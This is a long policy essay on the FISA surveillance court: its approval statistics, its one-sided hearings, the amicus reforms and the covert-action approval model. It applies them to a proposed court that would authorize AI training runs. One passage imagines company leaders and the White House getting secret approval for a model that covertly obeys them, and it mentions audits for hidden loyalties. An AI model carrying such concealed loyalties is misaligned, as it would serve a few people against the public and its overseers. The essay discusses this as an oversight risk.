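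The Bush administration first ran the program outside FISA and turned to the court only when press reports made it awkward to continue without a statute to rely on. The law allowed the FBI to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. According to Goitein and Patel, the court conceded that the vast majority of Americans had no link to terrorism, but reasoned that all the records were relevant because the government needed all of them to find the relevant ones. The court first approved the collection in 2006 without a written opinion, and wrote one only after Snowden's disclosures.

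Under that ruling, NSA analysts decided which phone numbers were suspicious enough to search for. In 2014 the Obama administration decided as a matter of policy that the court should review those choices, and the Justice Department asked it to start. The court gained a say over individual searches at the request of the agencies it supervised.

Goitein and Patel blame the statute rather than the judges: "The problem with the FISA Court is FISA." The comparison with ordinary warrants is also incomplete, because a criminal defendant whose case reaches trial can contest the search. Laurence Silberman, then a professor, raised this difference during the debate over the 1978 Act, and Congress responded by requiring the government to notify defendants when it used FISA evidence against them.

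Goitein and Patel found that such later challenges rarely worked. People who do not know about the surveillance cannot easily sue over it. Most foreign intelligence never reaches a trial, and as of 2015 no defendant had seen the application that led to the surveillance. Phone and internet companies may object to an order but have no duty to protect their customers, and only one had ever challenged a surveillance program. If a judge misreads the law in the government's favor, nobody appeals, and later rulings can repeat the mistake.

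The judges also depend on the government for their facts. In *Reimagining Surveillance Law* (2023), the law professor Emily Berman writes that the government repeatedly misled the court about the nature and scope of surveillance programs. She counts the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, among many violations over two decades.

Goitein (2026) restated the criticism in January testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. She said that once journalists had exposed President Bush's warrantless wiretapping, the government sought "legal cover" from the court. By her account, the court balked, and the government then went to Congress, which passed a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008. Within about a year and a half of going to the court, the executive thus had a statute that let it collect foreigners' communications with Americans without individual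 orders, even if a defender of the court could cite its refusal as proof of independence.

Congress has since tried to bring outside views into the court, but Goitein testified that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. She added that RISAA, the 2024 amendment, limited the issues that the court's outside advisers may address and favored former government personnel for the role.

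Concern about AI has led at least one policy group to the same criticism. FAI's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) recommends tighter surveillance law to keep AI from concentrating power, since AI can assemble detailed profiles from data that no human staff could read. It treats the existing oversight of surveillance as part of what needs repair, describing the hearings on Section 702 as one-sided and noting that the court has never rejected a certification outright.

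A training court with the same weaknesses could help the people it was supposed to stop. Suppose a company's leaders and the White House both want a model that secretly obeys them. They support the same application, the judge hears from nobody else, and the public cannot read the reasons for the approval. An engineer or a senator who objects would then face a federal court's ruling that the run is lawful, in addition to opposition from the company and the White House.

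Secret rulings could also change the meaning of a training law, as they did with the word "relevant". If the law required a run to be "acceptably safe", uncontested rulings could gradually lower that standard. Goitein and Patel's remedies for the FISC would apply too: someone to represent the people affected, more openness about rulings, and an easier way to challenge them in ordinary courts.

Openness should be easier for training than for surveillance, because a training run works just as well if the public knows about it, while a wiretap is useless once the suspect knows. A training court would need to protect trade secrets, security arrangements and dangerous technical details. It would have much less reason to hide that a company had applied, what the judge decided, or how the judge interpreted the law.

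### Warrants but not programs

Robertson, a federal trial judge in Washington, sat on the surveillance court from 2002 until 2005, when he resigned from it the day after *The New York Times* reported the warrantless wiretapping. In July 2013 he spoke at a workshop of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. According to The Hill's *Former judge calls for FISA court improvements*, he said the court was "not a rubber stamp" and that the approval figures left out the requests it had sent back for more work. He therefore agreed with Walton and Boasberg about individual applications.

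Robertson objected to the new job Congress gave the court in 2008. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) broadcast his remark that the change had turned the court "into something like an administrative agency" that makes and approves rules for others to follow. He did not consider that judges' work. Ordinary courts also review government policies, but after hearing an opponent. CBS News' *Former judge admits flaws with secret FISA court* reports his view that any judge knows the need to hear both sides. He suggested that the oversight board itself might argue against the government.

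Under Section 702, judges approve rules that cover far more targets than they could review individually. According to Goitein's testimony, the program had 291,824 targets in 2024, and only four certifications are now in force.

The rules also give analysts wide discretion. Goitein and Patel quote targeting procedures from 2009 that told analysts to weigh the "totality of the circumstances" and allowed them to rely on any one of three kinds of information. They argue that a judge who reads such a rule can conclude only that analysts could apply it lawfully in some case, not that they will do so in every case. Robertson largely agrees with them on this point. In his foreword to their report, he praised the court's judges and staff and criticized the "mission creep" of the statute.

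Berman (2016), in *Quasi-Constitutional Protections and Government Surveillance*, describes requests that would intrude heavily on privacy but that the government would probably not have dropped if the court had refused them. The court let these programs go ahead but added privacy protections to their minimization procedures, which were already a familiar part of surveillance law. Berman considers this resourceful because it kept the judges involved and avoided a confrontation they could not win. The bargaining counters the charge that the court gave the government whatever it asked for, but judges who bargain because a refusal would not hold have much less power than a veto would give them.

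Robertson's distinction makes the design of a training authorization important. Congress could have the court either rule on each run or approve a company's safety rules once a year.

| | Approval of each run | Yearly approval of a company's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | The chips, people, dates and safeguards for one run | General procedures for every run that year |
| Who decides that a particular run may start | The judge | The company, applying its approved rules |
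| What happens while the judge deliberates | The chips wait | Runs continue if the previous approval remains in force |
| Closest FISA procedure | An order about one target | A Section 702 certification |

Ruling on one training run at a time is closer to what Robertson thought judges do well, but a single application can still raise a question of policy, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Robertson's argument suggests that Congress or an agency should settle such questions by writing rules. The judge would then check whether the run stays under the compute cap, whether the company has reached the required level of security, and whether an auditor has searched the model for hidden loyalties. But rules written in advance can miss a danger that first appears in a new model, and a judge who could only apply those rules would have to approve the run anyway.

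In Berman's account, the FISC was in a weak position partly because some programs were already running when the government brought them to it. A judge reviewing training runs would be in a stronger position if the chips could not start without the court's signature. But if a company had already spent billions of dollars on a data center and the president publicly supported the run, the judge might still prefer to approve it with conditions rather than refuse.

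### Regulating AI like covert action

Congress could also leave judges out. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, proposes that the president personally approve the riskiest AI tools used by military and intelligence agencies. She takes the idea from the law on covert action, which covers operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. Before such an operation, the president must find that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The president must report that finding to congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally before the operation begins.

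Under Deeks's proposal, the president would sign an "AI Determination" before an agency could use a high-risk tool. The document would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use was lawful and necessary for national security and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The law would cover tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, such as AI that could start an armed conflict on its own, and tools whose exposure could seriously damage US diplomatic or military relations.

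Certain congressional committees would learn of each determination shortly after the president signed it, and the president would have to keep them informed of significant failures and changes. Deeks suggests that Congress might also forbid uses likely to influence American politics or public opinion. If presidential approval proved too slow, Cabinet members could sign determinations for their own agencies.

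Deeks expects the signature requirement to prompt review before anyone signs. Under the covert action law, several administrations set up an interagency group of lawyers to review draft findings. A president who must personally accept responsibility for a plan has a reason to have officials debate it first. Members of Congress who receive the finding can then question whether the plan is needed. FISA also relies on senior signatures, so Deeks's model keeps that part of the surveillance court's procedure but replaces the judge with notice to legislators.

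Deeks wrote about agencies' use of AI, not companies' training of it. A version for training might require the president or the secretary of commerce to sign a determination for each run above the threshold and send it to a few committees. Elected officials would make the policy choices that Robertson did not want judges to make. The procedure could also be faster than a court's.

Notifying Congress would not give it the power to withhold consent to a particular run. To stop one, Congress would normally have to pass a law, which the president could veto. This is a serious gap if the president is among the people trying to seize power. Notice would still make a secret plan harder to hide, especially if members of the opposition party received it, but they would be reading the executive's own description of the run. A training law could require both a senior official's signature and a judge's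 approval, as FISA does for individual surveillance.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact and one of law.

1. Do changes to draft applications amount to a real restraint? As a post on Lawfare observes, critics and insiders draw opposite conclusions from the same low denial rate. Defenders count a rewritten or abandoned application as the judge's work. Critics can reply that the government usually gets its surveillance in the end.

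2. Can anyone in a secret hearing take the place of an opponent? The court's staff lawyers look for weaknesses, but they advise the judge. Robertson wanted someone whose job was to argue the other side.

3. Do sworn statements and senior signatures make the facts reliable? The defenders' case needs officials to fear the consequences of a false application. The Carter Page case tests whether they do.

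4. Does the court find out when an agency breaks its conditions, and does it respond? Berman's bargain protects privacy only if agencies follow the rules they accepted. A safety condition on a training run would be worth just as little if the company could ignore it.

5. Does a refusal hold? The court's resistance to warrantless wiretapping ended with a new statute, and Berman describes judges who bargained because they expected the government to reject a "no". The defenders' view requires at least some refusals that the executive cannot get around.

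6. Is approving a program a judicial act at all? Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding concrete disputes, and Goitein and Patel argue that yearly approval of general rules falls outside that limit. A training authorization would have to come close enough to a warrant to escape the same objection.

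## What the approval rates show

In 2025 the surveillance court approved 61, 93, 99 or 100 percent of the government's requests for wiretaps and searches, depending on which requests are included and what counts as an approval. All four figures can be calculated from one report that the Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress in April.

### Two ways of counting

The Justice Department counts only final applications, and it filed 254 in 2025. Of these, 250 were for electronic surveillance and four were only for a physical search. The government withdrew none of the 250, and the court approved them all.

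The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which handles administration for the federal judiciary, starts its count a step earlier, with proposed applications. There were 257 in 2025. The court granted 157 as submitted (61 percent), modified the orders in 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The approval rate is 93 percent if modified orders count as approvals, and 99 percent if partial denials, in which the government still got some of what it wanted, also count.

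The two offices also define a denial differently. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an application as denied if a judge refuses the final version, or if the government withdraws the final version or never files one after learning that the court would not grant the request as written. The two totals for 2025 differ by three, which is also the number of full denials. The Justice Department's reports show the same match for 2021, with 391 proposed applications, 388 final ones and three full denials, and for 2022, with 324 proposed, 317 final and seven full denials. The full denials in those years were therefore almost certainly all drafts that the government dropped after a warning. Unlike a formal denial, a warning about a draft does not require written reasons, so these refusals may have left no opinion.

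An application counts as "modified" whether the judge adds a reporting requirement, corrects the description of a target or a phone line, tightens the minimization rules or shortens the surveillance period, so the count gives a minor correction the same weight as a serious new limit. The count also leaves out any change the government makes to its own application, even when the government had to supply more facts about probable cause to answer a judge's questions.

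A larger share of the bargaining takes place at the draft stage now than in 2017. For 2017, the Department of Justice reported modified orders in 154 final applications, while the Administrative Office, which includes changes at the draft stage, counted 353. In 2025 the two figures were 8 and 82. The categories do not match exactly, but these figures suggest that the share of modifications made before the final filing rose from a little over half to about nine in ten. A reader who saw only the Justice Department's count would conclude that the judges had almost stopped modifying applications.

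### The record since 1979

Until 2015 the public had only the count of final applications, which EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* lists by year. From 1979 to 2014 the government presented about 36,700 applications and the court rejected 12, or roughly one in 3,000. Three of those rejections were only partial. All 12 came between 2003 and 2009, so the court officially rejected no applications in its first 24 years.

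In those years, the court could decline to approve an application without the refusal being counted as a rejection. In 1997 a judge found probable cause but declined to approve the application as written, and gave the government leave to amend it. The government later moved to withdraw the application because it had become moot, and the year's total shows no rejections.

In 2002 the surveillance court approved two applications with changes. The government treated these approvals as partial denials and appealed. The Court of Review reversed the challenged parts of the orders, struck down one of the surveillance court's own rules and told it to grant the applications as submitted. The official tally for the year, 1,228 applications and 1,228 approvals, does not show that judges had tried to impose a limit and a higher court had removed it.

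The government also reported few modifications, in about 2.5 percent of applications from 2003 to 2014. For 2013 it reported 34 among 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, or 2 percent. Yet in October 2013 Walton told the Senate that more than 24 percent of matters had changed substantively because of the court's review. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains that his count included changes to drafts, and changes to the information the government supplied as well as to the powers it received.

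In the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, Congress required the courts to publish their own figures. The table covers requests for electronic surveillance, physical searches, or both.

| Report for the year | Applications | Granted as submitted | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from 8 June) | 857 | 697 | 155 | Included under "modified" | 5 |
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 |
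| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 40 | 27 |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 22 | 12 |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 20 | 3 |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 16 | 7 |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 13 | 1 |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

In the rows for 2023 and 2024, the outcomes add up to one less than the total because one application was still pending at the end of each year. The table excludes Section 702 certifications and requests for business records or for the numbers a phone dials.

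Over the ten full years from 2016 to 2025, the court received 6,960 of these applications. It granted 71 percent as submitted, modified 24 percent, denied 4 percent in part and denied 1.5 percent in full. Boasberg's estimate that one application in five has to change is about right, or slightly low. The 24 percent matches Walton's figure from 2013, but he used a broader definition, so the court's influence on applications may have changed.

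The change of method soon caused confusion. The Washington Times (2018) reported in April that the court had denied 26 applications in full during President Trump's first year, a record, compared with 21 in the roughly 40 years before it. (The 26 include two requests of kinds that the table leaves out.) The national security blog emptywheel objected in *Contrary to Reports We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018) that these figures could not establish a record. The objection is sound. For 2016 the Department of Justice reported no denial of any final application, in whole or in part, while the courts counted 26 partial and 8 full denials. If the courts had counted drafts in the 1980s, they might have reported more denials for those years too. FPRI's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018), from a foreign policy think tank, likewise warned that the raw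 numbers offer little insight on their own.

The same newspaper story put the approval rate at 71 percent, down from 79 the year before. Those percentages include only orders that the judges left unchanged, so they count every modified order as a denial. The letter that accompanied the 2018 figures to Congress, from the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2019), also contained an error. It gave 1,318 as the number of applications the court had granted without changes, but that was the total received across all categories. The court had granted 985 without changes.

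The fall in volume is harder to interpret. The government made 83 percent fewer requests in 2025 than in 2016. A Lawfare post on the 2021 figures described a wider decline in the use of national surveillance powers that began in 2019 and then accelerated. Full denials fell faster than requests. The court denied 51 of 2,514 applications in 2017 and 2018, or 2 percent, but only 4 of 894 from 2023 to 2025, or less than half a percent. The FBI may now prepare its applications more carefully or no longer draft weak ones, or the judges may have become easier to satisfy. Any of these would lower the denial rate, so the cause can't be determined from the rate alone.

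In 2025 the share of modified orders moved the other way, rising from 21 to 32 percent. This was the first full year after RISAA legally required written staff assessments of applications targeting Americans, and more scrutiny could explain the rise. But the count doesn't include the reasons for the changes, and with only 257 applications, a few dozen similar cases could account for much of the increase.

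### How two different courts produce the same rate

A numerical example makes it easier to assess Clarke's argument that agencies avoid filing requests they expect to lose. Suppose the government prepares 300 drafts in a year, and 60 of them are unsound, meaning that the true facts do not justify surveillance. Suppose also that government lawyers would withdraw 57 of the unsound drafts before filing with a court they feared, but none before filing with a lax one.

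| | Feared court | Lax court |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound drafts | 60 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Drafts the government withdraws | 57 | 0 |
| Final applications | 243 | 300 |
| Refusals, all of unsound requests | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal rate | 1.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Unsound requests approved | 0 | 57 |

Both courts deny about 1 percent of the requests they receive, but the feared court has stopped every unsound request, while the lax court has allowed 57 people to be put under surveillance without good grounds. The denial rate alone therefore can't show whether a court is a rubber stamp or whether the selection effect explains its few denials. The same is true of refusal rates at similar bodies in other countries.

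Counting drafts solves part of the problem. If the government withdrew the 57 applications because the court had warned that it would not approve them, the Administrative Office would record them as denials, and the feared court's refusal rate would rise to 20 percent. But neither office would record anything if the lawyers dropped the applications on their own because of the court's reputation.

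The real surveillance court's full denials, including warnings, came to 1.5 percent over ten years, so it has not been stopping large numbers of submitted drafts outright. If it strongly restrains the government, it must do so mainly by changing requests or by deterring agencies from submitting them. The courts' figures show many changes, but not how much they mattered. The evidence for deterrence is weaker.

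A little of that evidence appears in the annual reports. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the FISA court told the government in three matters in 2017 that it was considering appointing an amicus because the proposed application raised a new or significant legal question. Each time, the government either dropped the application or changed it so that it no longer raised the question. *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), a post on the blog emptywheel, interprets the government's responses as attempts to avoid an outside challenge. There was one more such case in 2018, two in 2019, one in 2020, and none from 2021 through 2024.

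Seven cases in four years are few, but they show government lawyers responding to the prospect of closer review, as Clarke would predict. They do not establish the motive in each case, since a lawyer might give up a minor request just to save time. The result is also not always good for the law, because the court never answers a question that the government withdraws, and the agency can raise it again in more favorable circumstances.

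A refusal can also have far more effect than the table shows. In January 2025 the court issued an opinion refusing to let the government use a surveillance technique. Under the Administrative Office's definitions, a judge who rejects one form of collection and approves the rest has denied the application in part, and so has a judge who removes a single phone line from a request. The two rulings would count equally. But the court's reasons for rejecting a technique give the government grounds to leave it out of later drafts, and the statistics don't include requests the government never makes. An opinion like this one is better evidence that the judges will refuse than another year of percentages would be, though one opinion can't show how often they do.

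### Ordinary judges approve nearly everything too

In criminal wiretap cases, ordinary judges are no harder to persuade than the surveillance court, though critics often quote the court's approval rate as if they were. According to official figures quoted in emptywheel's *Confirmed the FISA Court Is Less of a Rubber Stamp* (2017), federal judges authorized 1,551 wiretaps in 2016 and state judges authorized 1,617. Only two denials were reported nationwide, or about one in 1,600 applications. That year the surveillance court denied 8 of 1,485 applications in full, about one in 190, and 26 more in part.

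The comparison is less favorable to the surveillance court than it looks, because the court's eight denials include drafts that the government abandoned after a warning. The two reported wiretap denials would leave out any draft requests that prosecutors dropped because a judge seemed doubtful. By the Justice Department's count, the surveillance court denied no final applications in 2016. The figures do establish that an approval rate above 99 percent is normal when a judge hears only from the government, so the rate alone does not show that the surveillance court is unusually weak.

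*Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) looks beyond approval rates to how judges in Utah review search warrant applications. It analyzes more than 33,000 applications made over three years through the state's electronic warrant system, which police officers use to send requests and judges use to answer them. According to the appendix, the state courts could supply some details in bulk, including the officer, agency, court and dates, and the researchers extracted others from the warrant documents. Because the system is electronic, they could measure how long each judge took between opening a request and ruling on it.

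Judges approved more than 93 percent of the requests on first submission and 98 percent eventually, so roughly five of every seven that failed the first time were approved later. The median review took three minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds, and UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports that judges approved more than 3,000 in under a minute. After accounting for the warrants' length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had probably not read many of them carefully, or had not read them to the end, although a short, routine request may need only a few minutes.

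Utah's judges ultimately refused about 2 percent of requests, and the surveillance court fully denied 1.5 percent. Yet a typical Utah request gets three minutes of a judge's time, while the surveillance court's staff normally have a week to examine a draft. The similarity in refusal rates despite such different procedures strongly suggests that the rate doesn't measure how carefully requests are reviewed.

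The Utah system also makes applying for a warrant easier, which may bring judges more weak requests. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that the old procedure, in which an officer had to find a judge and answer questions, discouraged police from asking unless they were fairly sure of their grounds. Well over half the states now let officers apply electronically from almost anywhere. If officers now send weak requests that the old procedure would have discouraged, a judge who keeps approving at the old rate will approve more bad ones. A training court would face the same problem, since the burden of applying would deter few companies.

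### Measuring quality directly

The two courts in the example should be judged by the share of their approved requests that are unsound, which is zero for the feared court and 19 percent (57 of 297) for the lax one. An audit can measure this share, which refusal rates do not show.

If auditors drew 30 approved files at random from each court and checked whether each request deserved approval, they should find about six unsound requests in the lax court's files. The chance of finding none there is roughly one in a thousand. In the feared court's files they would find none. Auditors could therefore distinguish the two courts with 30 files from each, while decades of refusal rates might not be enough, provided the auditors can tell sound requests from unsound ones.

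An audit would have to reread each application to see whether the judge should have approved it on the facts it contained, and compare it with the agency's own records to see whether those facts were true and complete. A careful judge can still approve a bad request if the agency leaves out facts that weaken its case, so an audit of the application alone would fail to identify who was at fault. The surveillance court encountered this problem when an inspector general's December 2019 report on the Carter Page investigation revealed errors in approved applications, which led the court to open a separate case on the accuracy of the FBI's filings.

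Other measures would take less effort. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts could divide the modified orders by type, to show how often judges narrowed the surveillance and how often they only corrected a description. The court could publish how long its judges and staff spend on a typical application, as the Utah records made it possible to do for warrants. According to the Administrative Office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, Congress currently requires the numbers of applications and outcomes, information about outside advisers, and a description of any use of the court's contempt powers, but this information doesn't show whether the approvals were right.

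As a tougher test, officials could submit a few realistic applications that deliberately left out a fact or relied on weak evidence, and see whether the staff and the judge noticed. The judges would have to know that such tests happened, though not which applications were tests, and any order issued on a test application would have to be void. Some judges might object to ruling on invented cases, but the results would directly measure whether approval depends on the soundness of the application or is automatic.

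### Ten training runs

A court for AI training would have far fewer cases than any of these courts. Suppose it rules on ten applications in its first few years and refuses none. If its true refusal rate were 10 percent, the chance of ten approvals in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so nobody could take the record as a sign of laxity. The chance falls to 5 percent only when the refusal rate reaches about 26 percent:

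(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten approvals and no refusals are compatible with any true refusal rate from zero to about 26 percent. A court that never refuses anyone could have the same record as one that would refuse a quarter of its applicants over the long run.

If a training court refused one of its first ten applications, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true refusal rate would run from 0.3 to 45 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 percent, the court would need to approve 299 applications in a row. The surveillance court now handles about that many in a year, but a training court with ten a year would need three decades. This holds only if the applications are independent and the court's standards stay the same. In practice, a few companies would return repeatedly with larger versions of earlier runs, so each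 decision would add less information than an independent one.

Even if someone learned the true refusal rate, it could not show whether a secret court for AI training was working. As in the example of the two courts, a low rate might mean that companies had made their runs safe before applying, or that the judges approved whatever they saw.

One advantage of having so few cases is that auditors could read all ten files, including the drafts and the conditions the judge added. Each approved run would also produce a model that people can test, a check that no auditor of surveillance applications has. If the company forecast that its model could not help an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests showed that it could, the auditors could go back to the file and see whether the judge had reason to doubt the forecast.

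## One-sided hearings and the outside lawyers added since 2015

An audit can expose a bad approval only after a judge has given it. In most courts an opponent would point out weaknesses in a request beforehand, but the surveillance court hears applications *ex parte*, with only the government present. It does this because a suspect who learned of a planned wiretap would stop using the phone, and because the evidence behind the request is usually classified. To make up for the missing opponent, the judges rely on a stricter duty of honesty for government lawyers and, since 2015, on outside advisers.

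### The duty of candor

In an ordinary trial, each side presents its own case and leaves the other side to challenge it. When only one side appears, the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, require its lawyer to tell the judge every material fact they know, including facts that hurt their client. The surveillance court's rules of procedure build on this duty of candor by requiring the government to correct a misstatement or omission as soon as it discovers one, and to brief the court on any legal question or surveillance technique that the judges haven't considered before.

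A lawyer can disclose only what they know, so the duty fails if an agent leaves a fact out of the file. The duty also does not require the lawyer to argue the other side. A government lawyer who sincerely believes in a broad reading of a statute can describe the facts fully, explain that reading, and still leave the judge without the best argument against it.

### The telephone records

When the surveillance court approved the NSA's phone records program in 2006, the judges knew they were approving bulk collection, so more candor on that point would not have helped. They needed someone to argue that the word "relevant" could not be read that broadly.

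Outsiders could not do so until Snowden's disclosures in 2013. One leaked document was a court order to Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, could therefore show that the NSA was collecting records of its calls, and it sued. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the statute did not authorize the program. The judges held that the government could not collect everything just because some of it might matter to an investigation one day. They did not decide whether the program also violated the Constitution.

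Goitein cites the episode as evidence that judges are more likely to err when they hear only one party and nobody can appeal. She counts three ordinary federal courts that later found the program unlawful. The lack of an appeal may have mattered more than the lack of opposing argument. The trial judge in the ACLU's case heard both sides in 2013 and still ruled for the government. The ACLU won on appeal, whereas in 2006 the only party before the surveillance court had got what it asked for and had no reason to appeal.

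### The amicus panel

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk program and set up a panel from which the surveillance court can appoint an amicus (*amicus curiae*, "friend of the court"). The presiding judges of the surveillance court and the Court of Review choose at least five people who qualify for a security clearance and have expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people. Six are lawyers, including Laura Donohue, the historian of the court, and four work in computer security.

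If a judge decides that an application presents a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", the judge must appoint an amicus from the panel, unless the judge issues a finding that an appointment is not appropriate. The statute doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, judges may also appoint an amicus in any other case, or let an outside person or organization file a brief.

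The appointment of an amicus therefore depends heavily on whether the judge notices a new legal question in papers the government wrote. An application that combines familiar law with false facts raises no such question, and no amicus took part in the Carter Page applications. The government can also avoid an appointment by dropping or rewriting a draft, as it did seven times between 2017 and 2020.

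The amicus reads the application and any other material that the judge considers relevant, but the government does not have to hand over privileged documents. Goitein argues that amici still see too little of the underlying material. If the government wins, the amicus cannot appeal or require the judge to refer a legal question to the Court of Review.

### More appointments, narrower questions

In 2024 RISAA gave amici a regular role in one kind of case but reduced their freedom in all cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the court must now appoint at least one amicus whenever it reviews a Section 702 certification or the rules that go with it, unless the judge finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay.

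However, RISAA limits amici to "the specific issues identified by the court". Goitein objects that an amicus is useful largely for raising points the judge has missed. The law also requires appointees, where practicable, to have expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection, so she expects it to favor former officials. The court had appointed former officials before RISAA. David Kris, on the panel since 2016, once headed the Justice Department division that files the applications. Former officials know which questions to ask, which matters when the government holds all the documents, but they may also see the government's usual answers as normal.

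For 2024, the Administrative Office reported seven appointments of five people and no findings that an appointment was inappropriate or would cause undue delay. The office counts each appointment separately, even when two people serve in the same matter. At least three of the seven were for Section 702 reviews. That leaves at most four for the year's 352 other applications, or about 1 percent.

### What the amici changed

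An amicus took part in the January 2025 case in which the court refused to let the FBI use a surveillance technique. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, summarized the ruling when it released the opinion (ODNI, 2025). The court found that the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, each of the places or accounts it wanted to monitor. The summary doesn't describe what the amicus argued, and the judge might have refused without one.

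The reviews of Section 702 offer a better comparison, because one judge considered similar rules several times within a year. In September 2024 the judge approved changes to three existing certifications after hearing from amici on two questions. The first was how RISAA's new limits applied to material from older certifications, and the second was whether the NSA's rules for vetting foreign travelers protected Americans' privacy well enough. According to ODNI, the FBI's new rules already banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, whatever the certification, so the answer to the first question could have had little immediate effect on the bureau.

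The government then proposed a fourth certification covering international drug trafficking, which RISAA had just added to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence. Under that definition, information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself, but information about an American must be "necessary to" that ability. The NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and sharing the material did not state the stricter test. The government replied that the rules incorporated the statutory definition and that its analysts knew the standard.

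In February 2025, after amici had taken part, the court held that the agencies' rules for handling information gathered about Americans violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. According to ODNI (2025), the agencies rewrote the rules and the court approved the certification in April. The judge had accepted the government's broad view of which foreigners it could target, so the collection went ahead at its proposed scope under the tighter rules.

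While that case was pending, the government asked to renew the three older certifications. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), on 21 January the judge appointed Amy Jeffress and Kirby Mayo, the two lawyers already working on the drug certification. The judge asked them whether the government was reading the new drug provision too broadly, whether the rules were still lawful if its reading was right, and what limits would cure any defect. They had three weeks to write their brief.

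They reported that the government's small revisions to the rules raised no statutory or constitutional concerns, and that the judge's reasons for approving the 2024 certifications applied "with equal force" to the new ones. They repeated the arguments they had made in the other case about what the drug provision means. The court approved all three certifications on 18 March, the last day of its 60-day limit.

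The older certifications had the same gap in their rules that the judge had just found unlawful in the drug case. The judge let it stand because targets under the older certifications had to have some connection to a foreign government, a terrorist group or certain other activities, so analysts were less likely to collect irrelevant information about Americans. Both the government and the amici could have filed extra briefs on what the February ruling meant for the older certifications, but neither did. A lawyer with a client to protect would probably have filed one. The amici may have agreed that the cases differed, but they did not have to answer to anyone for staying silent.

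No change in the March outcome can be traced to the amici. They probably do not explain the February refusal either, because amici also took part in September, when the judge approved rules with the same gap. The more likely cause is the breadth of the drug certification. The amici may have helped the judge see why the breadth mattered, but the March opinion presents the reasoning as the judge's own.

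The public cannot yet read the next annual review, from March 2026, which has kept the program running since Section 702 lapsed, so nobody outside the government can assess it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the chair and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote a letter asking the administration to publish the order within 15 days, and Senator Ron Wyden read the letter into the record on 30 April. EPIC has since sued for the opinion, which it says describes "major compliance problems". Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, wrote in November that the program would shut down within a few months unless Congress renewed it, and lawmakers are now debating the renewal.

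### What real opponents have achieved

Parties with a stake in the outcome have done more than amici to change the court's reading of the law. One company contested a Section 702 directive, and both the surveillance court and the Court of Review ruled in secret that the law did not cover its type of business. Goitein, citing *The New York Times*, identifies the business as a data center for cloud computing. The government had to comply, but it then asked Congress to change the law. RISAA reversed the result by extending the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

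A criminal defendant has also obtained a ruling that the amici did not. The surveillance court does not require a warrant each time an analyst searches Section 702 material for information about an American. It considers whether the program as a whole is reasonable, an approach it reaffirmed in February 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal trial court ruled the same month that such searches do need a warrant unless a specific exception applies. A higher court had ordered the trial judge to examine the searches after the defendant won an appeal. The judge still let prosecutors keep the evidence, because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

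### Members of Congress at the hearings

RISAA also opened the hearings to twelve legislators, six from each party. They are the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence and judiciary committees in both chambers, and the two party leaders in each chamber. Each may attend or send up to two staff members instead. The court must also keep transcripts, and the Attorney General must notify the committees of each transcript within 45 days of receiving it or of the end of the matter, whichever is later.

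The people interviewed for The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency* doubted that attendance by members of Congress would achieve much. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, pointed out that the government and the court's staff often reshape an application before the hearing, so a visitor sees only the finished version. A former official feared leaks. Goitein saw a marginal benefit, since few members would find the time to attend, and considered the transcripts more valuable because many more members could read them.

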